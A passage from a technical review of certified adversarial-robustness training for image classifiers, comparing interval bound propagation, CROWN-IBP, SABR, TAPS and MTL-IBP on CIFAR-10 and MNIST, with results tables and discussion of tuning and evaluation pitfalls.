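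It first runs IBP forwards to get an interval for each hidden unit. It then works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with straight lines. Units that are always active or always inactive are already linear and need no approximation. If the interval runs from a negative lower limit l to a positive upper limit u, the ReLU is unstable and its output lies between two lines:

α z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l),

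where α is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. For a lower bound on the margin, the method uses the lower line where the unit's weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. Multiplying back through all the layers gives a single linear function of the pixels, a·x′ + c, that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the box is a·x + c − ε Σ|aᵢ|.

Both hidden units in the two-unit example are always active, so the backward pass multiplies out the weights and gets 2x₂. The minimum is 0.4 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is exact, and the proof succeeds. The method takes absolute values only after opposing contributions have cancelled.

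The backward pass starts from the margins, one for each rival class, so it takes roughly as much computation as one forward pass per class. The full CROWN method also runs a backward pass for every hidden unit, which is far too slow for training large networks. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) later used a technique called loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly, to remove the dependence on the number of classes.

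The training loss uses a weighted average of the two lower limits,

(1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP,

which is itself a valid lower limit because both of its parts are. At 8/255, β falls from 1 to 0 while the radius rises, so the last part of training uses intervals alone. At 2/255, where linear bounds work better, β stays at 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the tighter bounds were much better early on, but that the difference between the two nearly vanished by the end of the ramp.

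Intervals are sometimes tighter than linear bounds. With α = 1, the linear lower bound on a ReLU's output is negative for negative inputs, while the interval's lower bound is never below zero. Zhang and colleagues report that for a small CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 8/255, intervals certified 26.66 per cent of the test images, CROWN 17.32 per cent, and the method of Wong and Kolter 8.56 per cent. Training against one kind of bound can thus produce a network that is much easier to certify with that bound than with others that are normally tighter.

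With κ = 0 throughout, CROWN-IBP reached 45.98 per cent clean accuracy and 33.06 per cent certified accuracy at 8/255. Starting κ at 1 and ending it at 0.5 raised clean accuracy to 54.53 per cent but lowered certified accuracy to 30.45 per cent. CROWN-IBP beat IBP on both measures in both settings, and was less sensitive to the choice of network and the length of the ramp. It still needed 3,200 epochs of training.

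### Removing the need for a long warm-up

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traces the need for such long schedules to two problems and addresses each directly.

The first is that intervals explode before training even begins. For random weights with a symmetric distribution, the average interval width grows from one layer to the next by a factor of

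(n / 2) · E|W|,

where n is the number of inputs to each unit and E|W| the average absolute weight. The factor ½ arises because the ReLU removes half of the width on average. Common ways of choosing the starting weights keep the ordinary signals in a network at a steady size, but not the intervals. With Xavier initialisation, a standard choice, the factor is √n/4, which is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs per unit and 45 for one with 32,768. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

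A regulariser, an extra term in the loss, then keeps the intervals from widening during the warm-up. It penalises any layer whose average interval width exceeds the average input width by more than a set tolerance.

The second problem is that training makes too many ReLUs inactive. An inactive unit has the interval [0, 0], which adds no width to later layers, so making units inactive is an easy way to tighten the bounds. But a unit that is inactive for every image contributes nothing to classification and passes back no gradient that could reactivate it. Shi and colleagues counter this by adding batch normalisation (BatchNorm) to every layer. Earlier IBP networks had used it in some layers or none. BatchNorm shifts and rescales the inputs to each ReLU using averages over a batch of images, which Shi and colleagues compute from unaltered images. Centring the values near zero leaves more units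 active. A second regulariser penalises layers in which the active units contribute much more or much less than the inactive ones to the layer's mean and variance.

Both regularisers fade out as the radius approaches its target, and training then uses the IBP loss alone. The CIFAR-10 schedule has 160 epochs, with one at radius 0, 80 as the radius rises and 79 at the full radius. Shi and colleagues tested the components separately on CNN7, averaging five runs for each setting.

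| Training at 8/255, 160 epochs | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without BatchNorm | 42.92 | 30.57 |
| BatchNorm after convolutions only | 42.79 | 30.79 |
| BatchNorm after every hidden layer | 46.20 | 32.99 |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 45.41 | 32.37 |
| BatchNorm and both regularisers, old initialisation | 47.55 | 33.66 |
| All components | 48.28 | 34.42 |

BatchNorm accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained in certified accuracy. The new initialisation helps only with the regularisers, and on its own it slightly lowers both clean and certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation makes the network's outputs vary too little early in the warm-up, when the radius is still small and training is close to ordinary. BatchNorm also rescales every layer, which weakens the effect of the starting weights.

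The best of the five runs reached 48.94 per cent clean accuracy and 34.97 per cent certified accuracy. The next table compares this run with the earlier results. For the network of Gowal and colleagues, the table gives the accuracy certified with interval bounds, because Zhang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues also verified their networks that way.

| Method at 8/255 | Epochs | Clean | Certified |
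|---|---|---|---|
| IBP plus an attack loss (Gowal and colleagues) | 3,200 | 49.49 | 31.56 |
| IBP alone, final κ = 0 (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,200 | 41.57 | 29.19 |
| CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,200 | 45.98 | 33.06 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion (Xu and colleagues) | 2,000 | 46.29 | 33.38 |
| Improved IBP, best run (Shi and colleagues) | 160 | 48.94 | 34.97 |

Speed improved more than accuracy. Training took just over two and a half hours on a single graphics card, about a twentieth of the computing time Xu and colleagues needed. Whether IBP or CROWN-IBP did better also depended on the training schedule. With BatchNorm in every layer and only 160 epochs, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion averaged 30.33 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 32.99 per cent for plain IBP.

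Larger architectures did not improve certified accuracy. Under the same recipe, a Wide-ResNet averaged 34.09 per cent and a ResNeXt 33.09 per cent, compared with 34.42 per cent for CNN7. Gowal and colleagues had earlier found that the filters in their IBP networks had mostly near-zero weights, a sign that the training restricts what a network can represent. They therefore recommended larger networks, but noted that these also make the intervals wider at the start of training.

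## Why do looser bounds train better networks, and what do they cost?

On an ordinary network, a verifier that encloses each ReLU between straight lines proves far more than one that uses interval arithmetic. But training on these tighter bounds usually gives lower certified accuracy at 8/255 than training on intervals, even though the loss includes fewer outputs that cannot occur. One reason is that the tighter bounds produce a loss that is hard to minimise. Another is that interval training changes the weights until the intervals become nearly exact, which helps certification but lowers clean accuracy.

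### The paradox in numbers

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with intervals and with four tighter relaxations. A relaxation is a rule for enclosing the possible outputs of a ReLU in a simple shape:

- hBox keeps exact formulas for units that are certainly active or inactive, and uses intervals only for unstable ones.
- DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, which gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's early method.
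- CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU with the same lines as CROWN-IBP, but runs a backward pass for every hidden unit.
- CROWN-IBP (R) is CROWN-IBP without the later switch to the interval loss.

The tightness of each relaxation was measured by using it to certify an ordinarily trained network at 100 radii and computing the area under the resulting curve. The table gives this area for a CIFAR-10 network, followed by the certified accuracy after training with each relaxation.

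| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.02 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 0.04 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| hBox | 0.09 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| DeepZ | 0.25 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 0.28 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

Interval bounds came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP (R) led by 0.7 points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

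The CIFAR-10 comparison has two weaknesses. Each network was certified only with the relaxation used to train it, so a network might be more robust than that relaxation could prove. The training also differed: intervals and CROWN-IBP (R) got 3,200 epochs, while hBox and DeepZ got 240 and used random projections in place of exact bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) removed both weaknesses by using one schedule for all relaxations and certifying every network with the complete verifier MN-BaB. On a small three-layer network at 8/255, intervals still gave the highest certified accuracy, 25.72 per cent, against 22.97 for CROWN and 22.66 for CROWN-IBP.

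IBP, the looser bound, gives higher certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP at 8/255, but the order can reverse at smaller radii. *CTBENCH* reports 35.28 per cent for IBP and 32.59 per cent for CROWN-IBP at 8/255, compared with 55.99 and 57.11 per cent at 2/255.

### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, hBox training would do at least as well as interval training. For any fixed weights, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify, so it does at least as well on the best weights for intervals, and its own best weights must be at least as good. Yet hBox training reached 20.0 per cent where interval training reached 29.0, so it failed to find good weights that were available. The theorem applies only where one relaxation is at least as tight as the other on every network, which is true of hBox and intervals but not of CROWN and intervals.

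Jovanović and colleagues attribute the advantage of looser bounds to two properties of the loss, which a network with a single weight w can illustrate. The input x lies between −1 and 1, the hidden unit receives z = x + w, and the output is ReLU(z) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, z ranges from w − 1 to w + 1, so the unit is unstable and the true minimum of the output is 1. Interval bounds give this minimum exactly.

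CROWN's lower bound depends on which line it uses. If w is at most 0, the negative side of the range is at least as long as the positive side, so CROWN uses the line 0 and the bound is 1. If w is above 0, CROWN uses the line z, whose minimum is w − 1, and the bound is w. A step from w = −0.01 to w = 0.01 therefore lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01, although the network's true worst case has not changed. A loss with such jumps is discontinuous, and the optimiser cannot detect this jump from the gradient, which is 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

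hBox has jumps too, at the point where an unstable unit becomes certainly active. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x + w) and the output is their difference, which is always 0. While the units are unstable, hBox treats them separately and gives a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 it switches to exact formulas, the two units cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds of intervals and DeepZ never jump in this way.

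DeepZ suffers from the other problem, high sensitivity. In the first network, its lower line has slope (w + 1)/2, so its lower bound on the ReLU is

(w + 1)(w − 1)/2 = (w² − 1)/2.

The bound is quadratic in w after just one unit, because the slope of the line and the range of z both depend on w. Each later layer combines many such expressions. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest degree of the polynomials that can appear when the first-layer weights move along a straight line. For intervals the degree is always 1, so the bound is piecewise linear. For DeepZ and CROWN, the degree is at most 2 × 3² × 100³, or 18 million, in a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. The actual degree may be much lower, but a loss built from these bounds can have many local minima where training gets stuck.

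The evidence that these properties cause the poor results is weaker than the proof that they exist. In the most direct test, Jovanović and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with the intervals widened before every ReLU. They compared a constant widening with one that was never larger but jumped as the weights changed. With a constant widening of 2, certified accuracy was 73.4 per cent. With infrequent jumps it rose to 78.3 per cent, because the bounds were tighter on average, but with very frequent jumps it fell to 11.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. When the widening was only 0.01, the jumps made almost no difference. Discontinuity can therefore ruin training even when the bounds are tighter, but the test does not measure how much of CROWN's deficit discontinuity explains.

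Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations, but none of their many modified versions beat plain intervals. A change that improved one property often damaged another. For example, one variant of CROWN was continuous but much looser than the original, and it performed worse.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues left the relaxations alone and smoothed the loss instead. If L(θ) is the loss at weights θ, they minimise its average over small random changes to the weights:

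L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), with e drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ.

The noise changes the weights during training, whereas randomized smoothing adds noise to the images. In the one-weight example, averaging turns the jump at w = 0 into a steep but continuous slope. Balauca and colleagues prove that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable as long as the original loss does not grow too fast, and that its local minima are less sharp than the original's. On a small network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

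Computing the average exactly is infeasible, but two methods estimate it. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at pairs of weights, θ + e and θ − e, and moves towards the side of each pair with the lower loss. It needs no gradients, but each step took 256 evaluations, and some runs lasted more than a week on eight graphics cards. RGS (randomized gradient smoothing) averages ordinary gradients at just two perturbed points, which only doubles the computation needed for training. However, gradients on either side of a jump in the loss do not reflect the jump, so their average need not be the gradient of the smoothed loss. The guarantee therefore does not apply to RGS, the only one of the two methods fast enough for larger networks.

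The table below gives the results at 8/255. CNN3 and CNN5 are small networks with three and five layers, and the MTL-IBP row is for comparison.

| Network | Training at 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3 | Intervals | 34.63 | 25.72 |
| CNN3 | CROWN | 33.06 | 22.97 |
| CNN3 | Intervals with PGPE | 30.48 | 21.75 |
| CNN3 | CROWN with PGPE | 31.37 | 22.19 |
| CNN5 | Intervals | 41.05 | 29.12 |
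| CNN5 | CROWN with RGS | 40.10 | 25.25 |
| CNN5 | CROWN with RGS, from interval-trained weights | 41.66 | 29.25 |
| CNN5 | MTL-IBP | 44.53 | 29.62 |

With PGPE, CROWN does beat intervals, but only by 0.44 points, and both score below the networks trained without smoothing. Balauca and colleagues attribute PGPE's weak results partly to short schedules and imprecise gradient estimates. RGS is less affected by both problems, but on CNN5 it is still almost four points behind intervals. Starting from interval-trained weights closes that gap, but the final network is only 0.13 points better than the starting one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

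At 2/255, the same approach, CROWN with RGS, reached 54.91 per cent certified accuracy on CNN5, compared with 45.36 for intervals and 53.81 for MTL-IBP. Nobody has shown whether this advantage holds on the larger CNN7, because training it with CROWN's bounds takes too much computation.

The difficulty of the loss doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because smoothing didn't help at 8/255 as it did at a smaller radius. Balauca and colleagues speculate that the larger radius makes many more units unstable, so that certification requires stronger restrictions on the network than CROWN's loss imposes. Penalising large weights doesn't provide those restrictions. When Mao and colleagues added a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights to IBP training at 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 35.28 to 34.36 per cent.

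### When intervals are exact

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure how far training has adapted a network to intervals. Their propagation tightness is the ratio

τ = width of the exact output range / width of the interval bound.

The value of τ is 1 when the interval bounds are exact and approaches 0 as they become far wider than the exact range. In the earlier two-unit example, the exact range is half as wide as the interval bound, so τ is 0.5. τ is for comparing different networks under interval bounds, whereas the areas in the first table are for comparing different relaxations on one network.

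For a network with two layers of weights and no ReLUs, intervals are exact for every input box if and only if, for each input j and output i, the products

W₂[i,k] · W₁[k,j]

have the same sign for all hidden units k, with zeros allowed. In other words, every path from a given input to a given output must push the output in the same direction.

The condition severely limits what the network can compute. Four paths connect any two pixels to any two classes through a given hidden unit, and each of the four weights involved lies on exactly two of these paths. The product of the four paths therefore contains each weight twice, so it is positive if no weight is zero. Since each path must have the same sign as the total effect of its pixel on its class, the product of the four total effects must be positive too. For example, if brightening the first pixel raises the scores for both cat and dog,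 then brightening the second cannot raise the score for cat while lowering the score for dog.

With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 when d is 10. Setting weights to zero avoids the restriction, but each zero removes a connection. This may be why Gowal and colleagues found so many near-zero weights in their interval-trained filters.

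### Width, depth and training

Random weights are far from meeting this condition. For two linear layers with Gaussian weights and n hidden units, Mao and colleagues calculate an initial tightness of about √(π/(2n)), measured as the average exact width divided by the average interval width. For 500 units this is 0.056. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth, and for L layers it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. A six-layer network with 500 units in each hidden layer therefore has an initial tightness below 0.0002. Rescaling the weights changes the exact width and the interval width by the same factor, so the initialisation of Shi and colleagues, which stops intervals from growing, leaves τ unchanged.

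Computing a ReLU network's exact output range is intractable, so Mao and colleagues approximate it by keeping the pattern of active units fixed at each image and treating the network as linear nearby. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this overestimated τ by about 1.2 per cent after interval training. They report that the error stays low at radius 0.01, which they describe as larger than 8/255. But 8/255 is about 0.031, so the approximation is less well tested at 8/255 than their description suggests.

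Interval training greatly increases tightness. The next table compares training methods on a four-layer network. COLT trains without intervals, IBP-R uses them only as a weak extra term, and SABR propagates intervals from a smaller box around an attacked image. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | τ at 2/255 | Clean | Certified | τ at 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
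|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. Certified accuracy is highest in networks with low tightness at 2/255, but in those with the highest tightness at 8/255. At 2/255, IBP's restrictions therefore greatly reduce accuracy without any benefit. At 8/255, IBP-R has about 9 points higher clean accuracy than IBP but about 3 points lower certified accuracy.

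Theory only partly explains the rise in tightness. Mao and colleagues prove that, in certain linear networks, gradient steps on the extra loss caused by the radius do not reduce the tightness τ. The proof, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean, assumes that changing the weights affects the exact widths much less than the interval widths. For ReLU networks the evidence is experimental. In a three-layer network trained with IBP at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, tightness rose with the radius to 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it. With SABR, tightness depended mainly on the size of the small box passed through the network, and much less on the full radius.

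At 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training images they could certify with interval bounds. The share peaked at seven layers and then declined, even though more layers should make the training images easier to fit. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose, which they interpret as stronger restrictions on the deeper networks. By contrast, widening CNN7 from half to 16 times its normal width kept improving the fit, with diminishing returns, while tightness slowly fell.

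Width may help because interval bounds are loose through narrow layers. If the data vary in only 100 directions, a linear network can compress them to 100 numbers and restore them without loss. But for images with many more than 100 pixels, such a network typically multiplies the half-width of a box by about 8 when computed exactly and by about 64 when computed with intervals. A layer as wide as the input can pass the box on unchanged.

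At 8/255 the benefit of extra width is small and uncertain. Doubling the width of CNN7 raised SABR's certified accuracy from 34.12 to 34.95 per cent, but lowered IBP's from 34.17 to 33.98. Mao and colleagues' IBP result contradicts their claim that width improves certified accuracy in all settings.

### Unstable and unused neurons

These restrictions also affect individual neurons. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs, those that switch between active and inactive within an image's box, by drawing 50 random variants of each image from its box. Sampling can miss some unstable units, so it gives a lower bound on their share, while intervals give an upper bound. At 2/255, the bounds were 0.97 and 1.26 per cent of all units for IBP, and 1.53 and 3.42 per cent for MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10, as on MNIST, networks with certified training had fewer unstable units than adversarially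 trained ones. Having few unstable units shortens branch and bound, which is consistent with the very small share of images that a complete verifier leaves undecided for IBP at 8/255.

Mao and colleagues report that certified training also leaves more of the network inactive than ordinary training does. After ordinary training, an unaltered CIFAR-10 image activates 35.79 per cent of CNN7's units. On MNIST, the newer methods TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more units active at radius 0.3 than at 0.1, which may have helped them preserve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, no certified training method kept more units active at the larger radius, although adversarial training did.

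On MNIST at radius 0.1, networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP had more inactive units than those trained with IBP, but also higher clean and certified accuracy, so inactive units alone do not prove that a network has lost useful capacity.

The case against high tightness is stronger at 2/255, because Mao, Müller and colleagues varied the restriction within a single method at that radius. Shrinking SABR's box lowered tightness and raised both clean and certified accuracy, until τ dropped below about 0.5 and certified accuracy began to fall. At 8/255 the evidence comes mainly from comparing methods that also differ in other ways. Some of the *CTBENCH* networks at 8/255 have similar tightness but considerably different certified accuracy, and the network with the lowest tightness is not necessarily the best.

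## What did adding attacks to interval training gain at this radius?

Most newer certified training methods combine intervals with attacks to loosen the restrictions that intervals alone place on a network's weights. At 8/255, this has raised clean accuracy by three to six points but certified accuracy by less than one point. At 2/255, the same methods raised certified accuracy by more than eight points.

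### How each method combines intervals with attacks

The combined methods are designed to produce a loss between the IBP loss, which is usually above the true worst case, and the loss at an attacked image, which may be below it. For example, the earlier two-unit network has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2, the radius is 0.1, and its margin is the output, 2x₂. The true minimum margin is 0.2, but intervals give a lower bound of 0.

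SABR, introduced by Müller and colleagues in 2023, passes a smaller box through the network. It first runs a PGD attack to find a high-loss image in the full box. It then draws a box of radius λε around that image, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves the centre inwards until the small box fits inside the full one. Propagating intervals from the small box gives the margins used in the loss. In the example, the attack lowers x₂ from 0.2 to 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the small box has radius 0.05, so its centre moves back to x₂ = 0.15. The intervals give a lowest margin of 0.1, halfway between the true minimum and the IBP bound.

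TAPS cuts the network into two parts. Intervals pass through the first part and give a box of possible values for the units at the cut. PGD then searches that box for the values that produce the worst output from the second part. As Mao and colleagues explain, the overestimate from the intervals and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel. The search runs separately for each class, which makes TAPS slow. On the two-unit network, a cut after the hidden units would gain nothing, because intervals are exact for the one linear layer that remains. The second part needs at least two layers of weights for an attack to give a different result from intervals. STAPS, a variant, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full one.

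MTL-IBP computes both losses over the full box and takes a weighted average:

L_MTL = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_adv,

where L_adv is the cross-entropy at the image that PGD finds. CC-IBP averages the margins instead, and computes the cross-entropy afterwards:

m_CC = α · m_IBP + (1 − α) · m_adv.

With α = 0.5, the example gives a loss of 0.646 for MTL-IBP and 0.644 for CC-IBP. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss for the same α. Exp-IBP combines the attack and the interval bounds in a third way.

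The attacks make training slower. Melis and colleagues count a training step with IBP as about twice the computation of an ordinary step, and a step with SABR or MTL-IBP as M + 2 times the computation of an ordinary step, where M is the number of attack steps. De Palma used a single attack step at 8/255, so by this count each training step took about 1.5 times as much computation as a step with IBP.

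### Expressive losses and sound certificates

In 2024 De Palma and five co-authors gave these methods a common description. They call a training loss expressive if it has a setting α between 0 and 1 with three properties:

- At α = 0 the loss equals the loss at the attacked image, and at α = 1 it equals the verified loss, which for these methods is the IBP loss.
- For every α in between, it lies between those two values.
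- It changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.

MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR all meet the definition, with λ serving as α in SABR. The true worst-case loss lies between the two end values, so for each image some α reproduces it exactly. But that α differs from image to image, and finding it would require solving the verification problem. In practice, researchers tune one value for the whole dataset.

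Adding attacks makes the training loss unsound, meaning that it may be lower than the true worst-case loss. With pure IBP, a loss below log 2, about 0.693, proves that a training image is robust, because the loss can be that low only if every margin bound is positive. A SABR loss below log 2 proves only that the image is safe within the small box. With λ = 0.7, that box spans 70 per cent of the permitted range of every pixel value but has less than one part in 10⁴⁷⁵ of the full box's volume.

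An unsound training loss does not make the certificates unsound, because training only chooses the weights. Afterwards, a verifier computes bounds for the finished network over the full box, and these bounds are valid for any weights. If the training loss underestimated the worst case, the verifier certifies fewer images, but it never certifies a vulnerable one. Researchers do lose the assurance that a low training loss means the network's robustness can be proved. They also depend more on complete verification, since interval bounds alone may no longer be tight enough to certify the network.

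### The same methods under equal conditions

Published results suggested that certified accuracy at 8/255 had risen modestly but steadily, from 34.97 per cent for IBP to 35.44 for MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues doubted such comparisons because papers often quoted older figures obtained with a different verifier or time limit, tuned the older methods too little, and reported the best of three training runs. For *CTBENCH* they retrained six methods on CNN7 with shared code, one fixed random seed and the same complete verifier, and tuned each method's settings.

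They also corrected an error in how some earlier code handled BatchNorm. BatchNorm's averages could change between the attack and the loss calculation within a single training step, so parts of the loss came from slightly different networks. The error had prevented researchers from mixing in the loss on unaltered images.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Method | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned | 2/255, retuned |
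|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 67.49 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 67.60 / 57.11 |
| SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 77.86 / 63.61 |
| TAPS | 49.76 / 35.10 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 74.44 / 61.27 |
| STAPS | 52.82 / 34.65 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 77.05 / 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 78.82 / 64.41 |

At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrinks from 0.47 points to 0.13, or 13 of the 10,000 test images. All the methods except CROWN-IBP fall within a 0.3-point range in certified accuracy. The differences in clean accuracy are much larger, with MTL-IBP 5.8 points ahead of IBP and SABR 4.2 points ahead of IBP. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 8.4 points in certified accuracy and 11.3 in clean accuracy.

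The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks certified each of the 10,000 test images. All six certified 9,180 images, and none certified 452. If the networks failed independently, the expected counts would be 6,816 and nearly zero. Mao and colleagues found the same tendency on other datasets and architectures. They suggest that some images are inherently harder to certify, and that training on easier images first might help.

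### Comparing whole trade-off curves

*CTBENCH* still compares only one network per method, which Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy, treating clean accuracy as secondary. Someone willing to give up half a point of certified accuracy to gain several points of clean accuracy would choose different settings, and the ranking of the methods might change.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare all the good settings of each method. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on at least one. An IBP network with 50.98 per cent clean and 35.35 per cent certified accuracy, for example, dominates the *CTBENCH* network, which has 48.51 and 35.28. A second IBP network, with 52.59 and 35.09, has higher clean but lower certified accuracy than the first, so neither dominates the other. The settings that no other setting dominates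 form the Pareto front, along which a gain in one accuracy always means a loss in the other.

To find the fronts, Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 networks per method on each task, in three searches of 100. The searches varied the learning rate, the length of the warm-up, the radius used in training and the weights of the losses. A statistical model used the results so far to predict both accuracies for new settings, and each search then tried the setting predicted to extend the front most. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the searches verified networks with intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

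The next table gives the clean and certified accuracy of two settings per method from the resulting fronts. Kaulen and colleagues chose these settings for comparison with earlier publications.

| Method | 8/255, more certified | 8/255, more clean | 2/255, more certified | 2/255, more clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 50.98 / 35.35 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 |
| CROWN-IBP | 52.47 / 34.41 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 76.78 / 59.86 |
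| SABR | 54.93 / 34.96 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.18 / 35.27 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.95 / 63.99 |

When Kaulen and colleagues merged the four methods' fronts at 8/255 into one, all four methods contributed to it, whereas only SABR and MTL-IBP did at 2/255. They conclude that progress at 8/255 has stalled, since a method from 2018 that uses no attacks still offers some of the best trade-offs at that radius.

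They report that at 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP do best where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best where certified accuracy is high. The settings in the table show nearly the opposite. IBP has the highest certified accuracy, SABR has the highest clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP dominates both CROWN-IBP settings. The table shows only part of each method's front, so it doesn't refute their description, but it suggests that the order of the methods depends on small differences between individual networks.

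Tuning also reduced MTL-IBP's advantage in clean accuracy. At almost equal certified accuracy, it now leads IBP by 3.2 points, compared with 5.8 in *CTBENCH*. IBP improved largely because the search restored κ, the weight on the loss for unaltered images, which Gowal and colleagues had used but later researchers often set to zero. κ was among the most influential settings, and the best IBP networks often used larger values of it, together with longer warm-ups. Training on unaltered images can therefore provide some of the clean accuracy that researchers had credited to attacks.

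Two limits of the search may have held back the newer methods at 8/255. It capped both λ and α at 0.5, although De Palma used λ = 0.7 for SABR at this radius. It also used batches of 512 images, whereas earlier work on CIFAR-10 used 128. Kaulen and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that larger batches reduce performance. This may be one reason the search often failed to beat the best published certified accuracy at 8/255.

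A simpler experiment suggests that further searching would have gained little at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP settings and varied only α, over 20 values. At 8/255 this gave a front about as good as the 300-network search did, while at 2/255 the full search could do better. They also ran the search for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, which performed much like MTL-IBP at 8/255 but slightly worse.

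### Random variation and tuning on the test set

Networks trained with identical settings reach different accuracies when their random seeds differ. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their fronts with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to about 0.5 points. They therefore treat a difference of less than half a point from earlier results as insignificant. By that standard, neither MTL-IBP's 0.13-point lead over IBP in *CTBENCH* nor IBP's 0.08-point lead in the table above is significant. The differences in clean accuracy, at three points or more, are well above half a point.

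Averages over several runs are also lower than the best published figures. At 8/255, De Palma reports four-run averages of 35.16 per cent certified accuracy for SABR and 35.06 per cent for MTL-IBP. The six-run average for CC-IBP is 34.89 per cent.

Random variation matters more when researchers choose among many networks. If ten settings were equally good and their results varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best result would on average be almost 0.8 points above their shared mean. Some settings were on the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues because of this kind of chance variation. When the researchers averaged three runs per setting, some averages dominated others, so the points no longer formed a front.

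Researchers in this field also tend to choose their settings based on test-set accuracy, then report accuracy on the same images. De Palma acknowledges doing this to keep the comparison with earlier work fair. The settings then fit the peculiarities of those 10,000 images, so the reported figures overstate the method's accuracy on new ones.

Kaulen and colleagues tested this by repeating their searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and using the test set only for the final evaluation. The fronts from tuning on the test set dominated the new ones in every case at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop could instead come from having fewer training images, unless the final networks were retrained on all of them.

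This inflation affects every method, including IBP, so it changes their certified accuracies more than their ranking. The 35.4 per cent at 8/255 probably overstates by some margin what the same procedure would certify on new photographs.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 replace or supplement the attack loss with knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher, as in the earlier comparison by Melis and colleagues. Both methods use an adversarially trained CNN7 as the teacher.

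De Palma's CC-Dist, from February, matches the teacher's features, the 512 values that enter the last layer. Suppose feature i has the value tᵢ in the teacher for the unaltered image and aᵢ in the student for the attacked image, and intervals place the student's value between lᵢ and uᵢ. CC-Dist moves both ends of the interval towards aᵢ,

from (1 − α) aᵢ + α lᵢ to (1 − α) aᵢ + α uᵢ,

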